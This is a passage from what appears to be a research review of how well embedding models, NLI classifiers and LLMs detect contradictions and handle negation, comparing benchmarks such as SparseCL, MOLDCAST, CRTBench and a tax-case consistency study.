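where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖x‖₂ is the length of the vector. With four entries, the difference (2, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 2 and a length of 2, so H = (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. The difference (1, 1, 1, 1) also has a length of 2, but its sum is 4, so H = 0.

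Unlike cosine, this score can be high between one sentence and each of two others that agree, without being high between the two that agree. Xu and colleagues prove this with three vectors. The first has a 1 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. The second is the same except for tiny equal amounts from the third entry onwards. The third has a 1 in its second entry and zeros elsewhere. With 768 entries, the score H is about 0.001 between the first two vectors and above 0.95 between either of them and the third.

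Ordinary embeddings don't have this structure. On passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the median sparsity was 0.211 for both paraphrases and contradictions. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder with the contrastive loss, replacing cosine with H and using contradictions as positives and paraphrases as hard negatives. With this encoder, the medians were 0.281 for paraphrases and 0.632 for contradictions. The final score is the original cosine plus H multiplied by a weight, which they tuned separately for each dataset.

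The SparseCL experiments used ArguAna, which pairs arguments with counter-arguments from debates, and passages from two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and MSMARCO. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each HotpotQA and MSMARCO passage. One paraphrase served as the query, and the system had to rank the contradictions above the other paraphrases. The measure was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passages appear near the top of the first ten results. With the embedding model BGE, SparseCL raised the score from 0.658 to 0.704 on ArguAna, from 0.600 to 0.909 on MSMARCO and from 0.595 to 0.967 on HotpotQA.

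For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained embedding models to give contradictions high cosine similarity. On MSMARCO, BGE's score fell to 0.564, which fits the transitivity argument, but GTE, another model, improved from 0.603 to 0.651. SparseCL is also fast, taking about 0.003 seconds to compare a query with 100 stored passages, while a cross-encoder took 0.88 seconds.

### MOLDCAST's slots and clashes

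MOLDCAST describes each text by a number of slots. In each slot, the text has a commitment between 0 and 1, which indicates whether it fills the slot, and a value, which is a short list of numbers indicating what fills it. Training determines what the slots represent. The clash between a query *q* and a stored passage *d* is

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖²

where *a* is a commitment, *v* is a value, and the sum runs over the *n* slots. A slot adds to the clash only if both texts commit to it and their values differ. The final score is the cosine plus a multiple of K.

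Suppose there are two slots, each with a single number as its value, and the first happens to represent the number of residents. "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and its paraphrase both have a commitment of 0.9 and a value of 2 in that slot. The sentence with 1,400 residents has a commitment of 0.9 and a value of 5. The second slot doesn't apply to any of the three sentences, so they all have a commitment of 0.01 and a value of 0 there.

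- The 1,200 sentence and its paraphrase have the same values, so K = 0.
- For the 1,200 and 1,400 sentences, K = ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 × (2 − 5)² ≈ 3.6.
- If a query adds that the town had 200 dogs, it might have a commitment of 0.9 and a value of 4 in the second slot. Its clash with the stored 1,200 sentence is ½ × 0.9 × 0.01 × 4² ≈ 0.07.

The design is meant to distinguish a conflicting figure from a harmless extra fact, which cosine similarity alone can't do. Two sentences that agree can also be close to each other and both far from a third, so the transitivity argument doesn't apply.

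Another advantage of the squared difference is that standard search software can calculate the score for an entire collection. The square expands into separate terms, as in (2 − 5)² = 2² + 5² − 2 × 2 × 5, and each term is a product of one factor that depends only on the query and one that depends only on the passage. The system can therefore compute the passage factors in advance and score each passage with a single sum of products. Hoyer sparsity has no such expansion, so SparseCL first has to shortlist 1,000 passages by cosine. In its main configuration of 16 slots with eight numbers each, MOLDCAST stores 928 numbers per passage, while SparseCL stores 1,536.

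### How much of the gain needs the query

MOLDCAST and SparseCL performed about equally on Xu and colleagues' benchmarks. MOLDCAST averaged 0.857, with scores of 0.686 on ArguAna, 0.927 on MSMARCO and 0.957 on HotpotQA, and SparseCL averaged 0.860.

Banerjee and Usbeck then ran a query-free control, replacing each query's slots, or its SparseCL encoding, with the average over all test queries. Cosine still compared the real query with each passage, but the learned conflict score now depended on the passage alone. MOLDCAST kept between 79% and 95% of its gain over plain cosine, while SparseCL kept 79% on ArguAna, 63% on HotpotQA and 28% on MSMARCO. If the gains had come from comparing the two texts, they should have vanished.

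The contradictions were often recognisable on their own. In one from HotpotQA, GPT-4 described ice hockey as "a non-contact team sport played on grass", in which the players kick a leather ball. Others contained placeholder names such as John Doe, or claims that someone never won anything. A single MOLDCAST slot could distinguish HotpotQA's contradictions from its paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99 without any query. Natural language inference datasets have similar shortcuts.

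The clash still depends on the query. When Banerjee and Usbeck changed one fact in a passage, the clash rose at least seven times as much as when they deleted an article from it. But systems could gain on the benchmarks by recognizing what contradictions look like, so the benchmarks can't show which system compares texts better. Xu and colleagues also used SparseCL to clean up a collection containing contradictions written by GPT-4. The share of corrupted passages in the top ten results for HotpotQA questions fell from 44% to 2%, but the style of the passages may have accounted for part of that drop.

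### A test built from Wikipedia edits

To remove the shortcut, Banerjee and Usbeck took pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, where one sentence supports a claim and the other refutes it. They put both sentences into the collection and made a query from each by translating it into German and back. Each query must retrieve the other sentence in the pair. A preference for one sentence's style therefore helps with one query and hurts with the other. The test set has 3,932 queries, and the collection holds 41,888 sentences.

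The table shows how often the contradicting sentence outscored the sentence that the query paraphrases, not how often the contradiction ranked first in the whole collection.

| System | Real query | Query-free control |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.2% | – |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% |

Choosing between the two sentences at random would give 50%, so MOLDCAST still ranks the wrong one higher in most cases. Its score has to outweigh the cosine, which is almost always higher for the agreeing sentence. The 12.5% in the control comes from near-ties in cosine, where a preference for one sentence can produce the right ranking for one query of a pair but never for both. After subtracting the controls, MOLDCAST gains 27.4 percentage points from the comparison with the query, and SparseCL gains 10.7.

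Cosine's 1.2% also means that the embeddings placed the agreeing sentence closer than the contradicting one for nearly 99% of the queries. In AVA, by contrast, many models put the wrong statement closer, because the hard negatives copy the anchor's words and the paraphrases don't. The two Wikipedia sentences are almost identical, so a reworded query is about equally far from both in wording, and the changed fact decides the order. Together, the results suggest that embeddings reflect many small changes of fact but give them less weight than changes of wording. The Wikipedia test makes the fact easy to detect, though, because Banerjee and Usbeck kept only queries that preserved every number and capitalised word.

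On this test, SparseCL's sparsity score failed to distinguish contradictions (median 0.209) from agreeing sentences (median 0.210), even though Banerjee and Usbeck had reproduced the published HotpotQA result with the same training procedure. They attribute the failure to the query differing from both sentences in so many words that one changed fact hardly affects how concentrated the difference is. SparseCL relies on paraphrases differing diffusely and contradictions differing in a few places, but this pattern breaks down when a contradiction is also reworded, as it usually would be in separate documents.

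### What MOLDCAST learned

About 61% of the test queries involve a changed number, and MOLDCAST learned to encode numbers. Banerjee and Usbeck checked this with five sentence templates, such as ones about a town's residents and a team's wins, filled with the numbers from 1 to 100 as digits and as words. The same number in two different templates produced about 5% as much clash as two different numbers. "Six" and "6" clashed about half as much as different numbers, and numbers with the same last digit clashed about a quarter less than other pairs.

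The model detects whether two numbers are the same, but not how far apart they are. It treats 6 and 7 as no less contradictory than 6 and 90, and "about 1,200" and "1,250" as no less contradictory than 1,200 and 9,000.

All 16 slots also committed on every passage and behaved like copies of one another, instead of dividing the work as intended. Low commitments therefore can't be what stops an extra fact from causing a clash in the trained model. When Banerjee and Usbeck ranked passages by the clash alone, unrelated ones came first, so the system relies on cosine similarity to keep to the subject. It would probably also flag "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" against "The town had 1,400 residents in 2020", though both can be true. MOLDCAST could still be useful for collecting candidates for another reader to check. But only 1% of the benchmark's queries involve an added or removed negation,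 so the benchmark can't show how well MOLDCAST handles those changes.

### Negation in medical search

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) report a much worse failure in *Negation is Not Semantic*. They were preparing for a 2025 contest at TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. Entrants had to find medical papers that support a given statement and papers that contradict it. The team developed their designs using SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labelled claims, and tested them on 188 cases, 64 of which were contradictions. They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 if the first correct result is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, and so on.

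Their most elaborate design searched by embeddings with 25 negated rewordings of each claim, and it scored 0.023 on contradictions. The abstract attributes this to "Semantic Collapse", meaning that the embeddings of affirmed and negated statements were indistinguishable. But the study's other results point to a different cause:

| Design | Score on contradictions |
|---|---|
| Word search, no negation filter | 0.109 |
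| Word search and embeddings combined | 0.385 |
| Embedding search with negation filter | 0.766 |
| Word search with negation filter | 0.750 |

The filter keeps only sentences that match one of 23 common patterns of clinical negation, such as "no evidence of", and an NLI model then classifies those sentences. With this filter, embedding search did as well as word search. Later steps could not have recovered any contradicting abstracts that the embedding search missed.

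The study's conclusion attributes the 0.023 to "probabilistic miscalibration", and a worked example in the appendix supports this explanation. The claim in the example is that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, while the abstract links it to a poor prognosis. The NLI model gave a contradiction probability of 0.99 in one direction and 0.00 in the other. The scoring formula averaged these to 0.50 and then subtracted a penalty for apparent agreement, which pushed the right abstract far down the ranking after the search had already found it.

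The filter's success didn't carry over well to the contest, which covered 30 million documents. Sahoo and colleagues scored an F1 of 8.57 out of 100 on contradictions in the automatic evaluation, though this was second among the teams. Human assessors put the system's strict precision at 5.0%. Contradictions are much rarer in a collection of that size than in SciFact, and the writing is more varied. A filter for negation words would also miss any conflict that contains none, such as the one between 1,200 and 1,400 residents.

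### Negation in image search

Alshehri and colleagues also found that the logical words in a caption have little effect on how CLIP, the image–text model, ranks images. CLIP ranked images almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. Changing "and" to "or" in a caption affected the ranking no more than a trivial rewording did. For captions that mention two objects, the similarity score roughly follows the average of the scores for each object, whichever logical words connect them.

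The signal for "no" can be partly recovered from the caption's embedding. Amplifying the part of the embedding that the object itself doesn't explain raised the share of correctly ordered images from 12% to about 66%. Amplification didn't help with "neither X nor Y", where this part points the wrong way. So the failure on "no" comes from the similarity score, but the failure on "neither X nor Y" comes from the encoding itself.

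Their remedy is a small neurosymbolic system. An LLM splits the caption into objects and logical words, CLIP estimates the probability that each object is present, and ordinary arithmetic combines the probabilities. They tested the system on choosing which of two captions fits an image, where the captions often differ only in their logic, such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". CLIP alone chose correctly 58.3% of the time, the best retrained version 73.2%, and the neurosymbolic system 85.5%. The neurosymbolic system's accuracy fell to 76.0% for objects that CLIP recognises poorly.

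This is good evidence for Xie and Du's view as it applies to similarity scores, because explicit logic did better than further training. But the task suits the method unusually well. An image either contains an umbrella or doesn't, and CLIP can usually detect it. Policy documents don't come with a list of yes-or-no facts, so a system comparing two of them would first have to extract one from the text.

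### Whether training for negation carries over

Retraining can make embedding models much better at handling negation, as Truong and colleagues found with MPNet on the NevIR test. Their comparison with an earlier model, NegMPNet, shows how much such gains depend on the test. NegMPNet's developers built it by training MPNet on about 80,000 sentence pairs from negation datasets. It had the best result on the Cannot test, whose training data it had seen. On ExcluIR, which has queries such as a request for an actor's films other than a named one, it scored 46.8%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 69.3% that MPNet scored without this training.

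Truong and colleagues' model improved on MPNet in all four negation tests, including ExcluIR, where it reached 73.1%. They credit the variety of their examples, which negate sentences with "not", with words like "nobody", with prefixes and with antonyms. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found a similar effect when training a model to predict whether the next sentence will contain a negation. Training on forms such as "unable" raised the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 46.8% to 50.1% on questions about negated text, compared with 48.3% after training on single words such as "not".

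Even varied training made MPNet worse at general retrieval. When Truong and colleagues trained it on the negated examples without the hedged ones, its retrieval score on a smaller set of general benchmarks dropped from 48.5 to 30.9. Adding the hedged examples raised the score only to 34.6. Moving negated sentences away from the originals apparently conflicts with the main purpose of a search model, which is to find texts on the same subject.

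Plain cosine similarity therefore detects conflict poorly. Training can improve it, but the largest gains came on test sentences made the same way as the training sentences, and they shrank or vanished on sentences from other sources. Truong and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM that reads a query and both documents together, on NevIR. It scored 74.0% with no training on negation, against 40.6% for the retrained MPNet. Llama is far larger than MPNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the texts together, but it suggests that the failures of embedding models are a poor guide to what LLMs can do.

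## Tests that ask a model directly whether statements conflict

The simplest test is to show a model two statements together and ask whether they conflict. Early work used NLI classifiers, which judge a second sentence (the hypothesis) against a first (the premise). By 2018 the best of them correctly labelled about 86% of the pairs in Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption dataset, but part of that success came from shortcuts.

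### Two shortcuts in NLI classifiers

One shortcut is to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It scored 67.0% on the photo-caption dataset, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied writing, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

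This works because the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. For example, one worker asked to contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words like "nobody" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

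Gururangan and colleagues then tested classifiers that read both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on pairs that the hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. Using the hypothesis alone had led to the wrong label in the second group, so the classifier must have compared the sentences to some extent, but its overall score made it look better at this than it was.

The other shortcut is to read high word overlap as agreement. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. They generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, and the shortcut fails on half the pairs. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI scored below 10% on most types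 of pair where the shortcut fails, while guessing would score 50%. BERT, the strongest, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

These pairs test whether a model wrongly judges that one sentence follows from another, not whether it can detect contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label because the two can be hard to tell apart in pairs like "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", which could both be true. Adding similar pairs to the training data reduced the errors, so the classifiers had failed at least partly because they had seen too few such examples.

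*Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (Achard, 2024) focuses on contradictions. A small classifier with 89.2% accuracy on the photo-caption data got only 62% of 100 contradictions right after Achard rewrote each pair to share more words. For example, it labelled a pair describing a worker "on top of a restaurant" and a worker "in a restaurant" as entailment. Training on another 100 rewritten pairs, mixed with 200 ordinary ones, raised the score to 75%. But Achard had first experimented to find edits that fooled this classifier. Without extra training, the classifier scored 91.2% on the most similarly worded contradictions in the ordinary test set, so word overlap alone did little harm.

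Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried to remove the shortcuts by training a 14-million-parameter classifier on the photo-caption data with less weight on pairs whose label a hypothesis-only model predicted confidently. Each pair's weight was proportional to 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's confidence, so a pair at 0.4 counted about 3.7 times as much as one at 0.95. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of predictions that matched the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

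That drop is hard to interpret, because even a perfect classifier would match the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. The new weights removed most of the suspicious agreement if 45.8% is correct, but there was none to remove if 57.7% is correct. Either way, the retrained classifier still did poorly on negation and numbers, which are very important for finding conflicts.

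In his review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) concludes from this research that LLMs handle NLI by recognising patterns and do worse outside their training domain. The evidence comes mostly from BERT and similar classifiers, with Llama-2 and Mistral as the only LLMs. In one of the studies Lappin cites, the best classifier lost only about 2% when it moved between areas of computer science, though human experts did much better throughout. The review summarises the classifier results fairly but offers little evidence about current LLMs.

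### Whether answers survive a change of wording

An LLM can answer logical questions without training on a particular dataset's labels. Researchers therefore look for other signs of shallow reading, such as answers that change when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduced CRTBench, which has 350 families of questions. Each family has a base question and four reformulations with known answers. In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and the fact that it is raining. The answer is yes.

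One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Both versions rule out rain with dry ground, so the answer is still yes. But the reader now has to work backwards. If the ground were dry, it would not be raining, but it is raining, so the ground must be wet. The other reformulations ask whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet" (yes), whether the ground is not wet (no), and whether the ground is "made wet" (yes).

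These questions test conflict detection indirectly, because a conclusion follows from premises exactly when the premises conflict with its denial. For example, "It is raining" and the rule together conflict with "The ground is not wet".

Base accuracy is the share of base questions that a model answers correctly. Family consistency is the share of families in which it answers all five questions correctly. Each of the last two columns shows how often a model answers both the base question and that column's reformulation correctly.

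| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
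| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

Family consistency would be lower than base accuracy even if all five questions were equally hard, because a model must answer all five correctly. But a model that answered each question correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would still get all five right in 94.6% of families. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 60.3%, so the reformulations must be much harder for it than the base questions. Rewording alone doesn't explain the gap, because the model scored 98.7% on the passive-voice versions.

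A model that answered a whole family wrongly but coherently would also count as inconsistent. This can have had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini's result, because the model got nearly all the base questions right. It did contradict itself in most of the families it failed.

Setting GPT-5.4-mini to high reasoning effort, which makes it work through intermediate steps before answering, raised its consistency by 25 points. Telling it to think step by step without that setting raised consistency by only 1.4 points. So asking for reasoning in the prompt is not equivalent to using a model's trained reasoning mode.

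High reasoning effort gave GPT-5.4 no overall gain because its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all of which CRTBench counts as wrong. Without the quantifier families, reasoning would have raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen attribute the quantifier failures to excessive caution, but the model may have applied a stricter convention than the answer key. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" doesn't entail "Some unicorns are white", because the first statement is true and the second is false if there are no unicorns. The inference is valid in traditional logic, which assumes that every class has members. If many of the quantifier questions depend on that assumption, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible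 answer to them.

The near-perfect score of o4-mini on CRTBench may also overstate how well it reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that it consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on writing and checking formal proofs. On one set of proof-writing problems it solved 6%, while the related model o3 solved 22%. CRTBench's questions are short and follow templates, so a model can do very well on them and still fail at longer chains of reasoning.

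### Negation blindness

A model can also contradict itself by giving the same answer to a question and its negation. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) calls this negation blindness. In its example, a model reads a passage about Jimi Hendrix and is asked who set fire to his guitar at the 1967 Monterey Pop festival. It correctly answers "Jimi Hendrix", but gives the same answer when asked who did *not*.

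The score is the share of all questions for which a model gives the original correct answer to both versions. The tests covered GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku in four formats: yes/no, multiple choice, fill-in-the-gap and free answer. Scores ranged from 26% to 68%. The highest scores, which are the worst, came from multiple choice. In the Hendrix example, three of the four options are correct answers to the negated question, so random guessing would be right 75% of the time. Even the best model answered only 65% of the negated multiple-choice questions correctly, and Llama only 31%, so the models evidently tended to choose the original answer.

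Larger models did better. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 37 points lower on multiple-choice blindness than the 8-billion version. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025), which tests entailment in several languages using pairs that differ in negation, also reports that larger models may handle negation better. Prompting for intermediate steps usually helped but made GPT-3.5 worse on yes/no questions. Training for longer reasoning helped more. It cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's blindness on free answers from 46.9% to 17.4%.

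Newer models still have this problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark of 105,048 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" It measures how often a model that answers the original prompt correctly changes its answer for the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, the models repeated the original answer, such as naming Madrid both times. These figures can't show whether newer models are better or worse than those Kim and colleagues tested, because the questions differ and the two scores use different denominators.

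The questions are also strange. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a helpful reader might treat the "not" as a typo. A model that does so is marked wrong, just like one that overlooks the word.

But charitable correction doesn't easily explain why models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found that negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a common alternative, such as Paris. When the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to stop the model from repeating it. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with models missing the negation more often in questions about famous people and things.

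*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that negation affects a model's predictions but is outweighed by other influences. Zhou and colleagues had six open models complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", where the wrong answer is "bird". The models rated the right word as more likely than the wrong one for 92–97% of the positive sentences but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction for 95–98% of the sentences. When the researchers stopped the later layers from using earlier words, Mistral's accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. Some of those layers had been making words associated with the topic more likely, regardless of the negation.

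A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions has in effect contradicted itself. It may still recognise the contradiction if someone points it out. On CRTBench, GPT-5.4 correctly answered both a yes/no question and its negated version in 98.6% of families. Judging a negated statement seems to be much easier for an LLM than producing a new answer that respects the negation, and conflict detection mostly requires judging.

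### Validity confused with plausibility

A different error arises when an argument's validity doesn't match the truth of its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (given that canines exist), but its conclusion is false.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 such three-line arguments, called syllogisms. Half have true conclusions, which they call plausible, and half have false ones. They asked ten LLMs from the Qwen and Gemma families whether each argument was valid, once for an immediate answer and once for an answer after written steps. The table shows accuracy for two models.

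| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The models were most accurate when valid arguments had plausible conclusions and invalid arguments had implausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this bias, the content effect, by averaging two differences in accuracy. Among valid arguments, they subtracted accuracy on implausible conclusions from accuracy on plausible ones, and among invalid arguments they did the opposite. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference to the model's answers, and 1 means that it determines them completely. When Qwen2.5-32B answered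 immediately, the differences were 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, for a content effect of 0.348. When it wrote out steps before answering, the effect fell to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, writing out steps reduced the effect from 0.213 to 0.014.

They then examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for "invalid" answers from those for "valid" answers to get a validity direction, and did the same with "false" and "true" answers to get a plausibility direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while the cosines between validity and two control concepts were between −0.17 and 0.13. Shifting activations along the plausibility direction could flip a model's answer about validity, so the overlap affects behaviour.

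Correcting for the overlap reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly over the four types. Writing out the steps raised accuracy to 94.6%, so working through the argument did more than remove a bias. Across the ten models, written steps did not significantly change how closely the two directions aligned.

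A conflict checker with this bias would do worst on documents that depart from common practice. Suppose a clinic's rules imply that it opens on Christmas Day, but a notice announces that it will be closed. The notice is so plausible that a model might accept it without working out what the rules imply.

### Short questions compared with real use

Xie and Du hold that LLMs have no built-in mechanism for checking whether conditions are compatible. But o4-mini scored above 96% on CRTBench and Qwen3-14B scored above 96% on syllogisms, both without a solver, which is hard to reconcile with such a general claim. These scores support the competing view that time to reason closes much of the gap, at least when the relevant statements are short and next to each other.

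These tests, however, direct the model to a particular inference. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing errors that the same models reject when shown the inference on its own. Even top models that scored well on the separate tasks did this. A correct verdict on an isolated pair of statements is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice the same conflict while doing another task. Tests such as ConInstruct, which puts conflicting instructions in a prompt, examine that ability more directly.

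Accuracy on chosen pairs also does not carry over to a whole collection. A handbook with 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose 50 of them conflict, and a model recognises all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would mark a real conflict.

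## Tests in which the conflict is present but not pointed out

People usually ask a model to do an ordinary task, such as working out a tax bill or writing an email, and seldom ask it to check their notes for contradictions. Several studies recreate this situation by setting an ordinary task with inconsistent input and checking whether the model mentions the inconsistency. CRTBench, by contrast, requires one particular inference.

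*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives this example: "John is taller than Mary. Mary is taller than John. Who is taller?" The small models Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4b and Llama-3.2-3B all answered "John".

### Three ways to miss a conflict

The answer "John" could have any of three causes:

- **Failing to represent the conflict.** Nothing in the network's internal activations distinguishes these two sentences from a consistent pair about the same people.
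- **Failing to look for it.** The model could work out that the sentences conflict, but the question asks for the taller person, and the first sentence already supplies one.
- **Failing to report it.** The model detects the conflict, perhaps even in its written reasoning, but leaves it out of the answer.

Only a failure to represent the conflict supports the claim that neural models register topic alone. If a network registered only the topic, it couldn't distinguish consistent from inconsistent statements about John's and Mary's heights, and rewording the question wouldn't help. But a model that flags the conflict when asked to check, and doesn't flag consistent text, must be able to distinguish them. If it missed the conflict earlier, it either didn't check for it or didn't report it, and a different prompt might fix that without a logic solver.

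The most informative experiments therefore give a model the same input with two different questions, but the study with the most striking scores didn't.

### Inconsistent premises in logic puzzles

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none were frontier models. The models first had to follow chains of rules from a starting fact to a conclusion, and most were right at least 95% of the time even when the chains had 128 steps.

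The inconsistent puzzles use a chain of only five steps. With letters replacing the benchmark's meaningless words, the rules are "If A then B", "If B then C" and so on up to F. The premises also include that A is true, that C is false, and at least one irrelevant rule. The question is whether F is true. The premises conflict because A implies B and B implies C, so C must be true.

All five small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer directly, scored zero on 40 puzzles each. Two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, got one puzzle right out of 640 between them. The nine reasoning models scored between 0.075 and 0.725. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b tied for the top score with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is less than half its size.

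The prompt allowed three answers, "True", "False" and "Indeterminate", and only the last counted as correct. But it included no instruction to use "Indeterminate" when the premises conflict. It would be reasonable to use that word only when there is too little information, whereas these puzzles have too much. "True" is also a valid deduction, because the chain from A leads to F. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so "False" is equally valid. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a convention and that the scores can't show whether a model detected the conflict internally.

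The correct answer to every consistent puzzle was "True". A program that always answered "True" would therefore get full marks on the long chains and zero on the inconsistent puzzles, as the five small instruction-tuned models did. Some of these models made occasional mistakes when there were many irrelevant rules, so they weren't giving the same answer every time, but their zeros are still weak evidence that they can't detect conflict. The gap between the two groups is also hard to attribute to training alone, because the instruction-tuned models were limited to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while the reasoning models were allowed at least 6,144.

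The order of the premises mattered too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.90 when "C is false" came after the chain and 0.55 when it came before. The premises were equally inconsistent in both cases, so the model could evidently detect this sort of conflict but often didn't. Two of the larger reasoning models, however, did better when the contradiction came first.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory positions of objects on a fictional map. The prompt let the model either infer how two of the objects were related or point out that the relationships were inconsistent. The reasoning model o4-mini pointed out the inconsistency in 99% of 380 cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama-3-8B in 9%. So an unclear answer option can't fully explain poor scores. Models that answer without extended reasoning often miss a conflict spread over several statements,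 even when the prompt mentions the possibility.

### The same tax case, solved and checked

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) asked two questions about the same input. They started with 91 descriptions of American taxpayers, each with a known tax bill, and made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they filed separately. The altered version also states that they filed jointly.

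Six LLMs were given the relevant law and asked for the tax due, or for "null" if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate call, each model was asked whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, with "missing" and "contradiction" among the possible answers. GPT-5 mini calculated the correct $6,621 for the original case and gave the same figure for the contradictory version. When asked to check the contradictory version, it answered that the facts described the couple as filing both jointly and separately.

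The table gives percentages. An answer to an original case counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true figure.

| Model | Original cases correct | Conflicting cases left unanswered | Conflicts flagged when asked | Original cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 4.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
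| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 7.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 4.4 |

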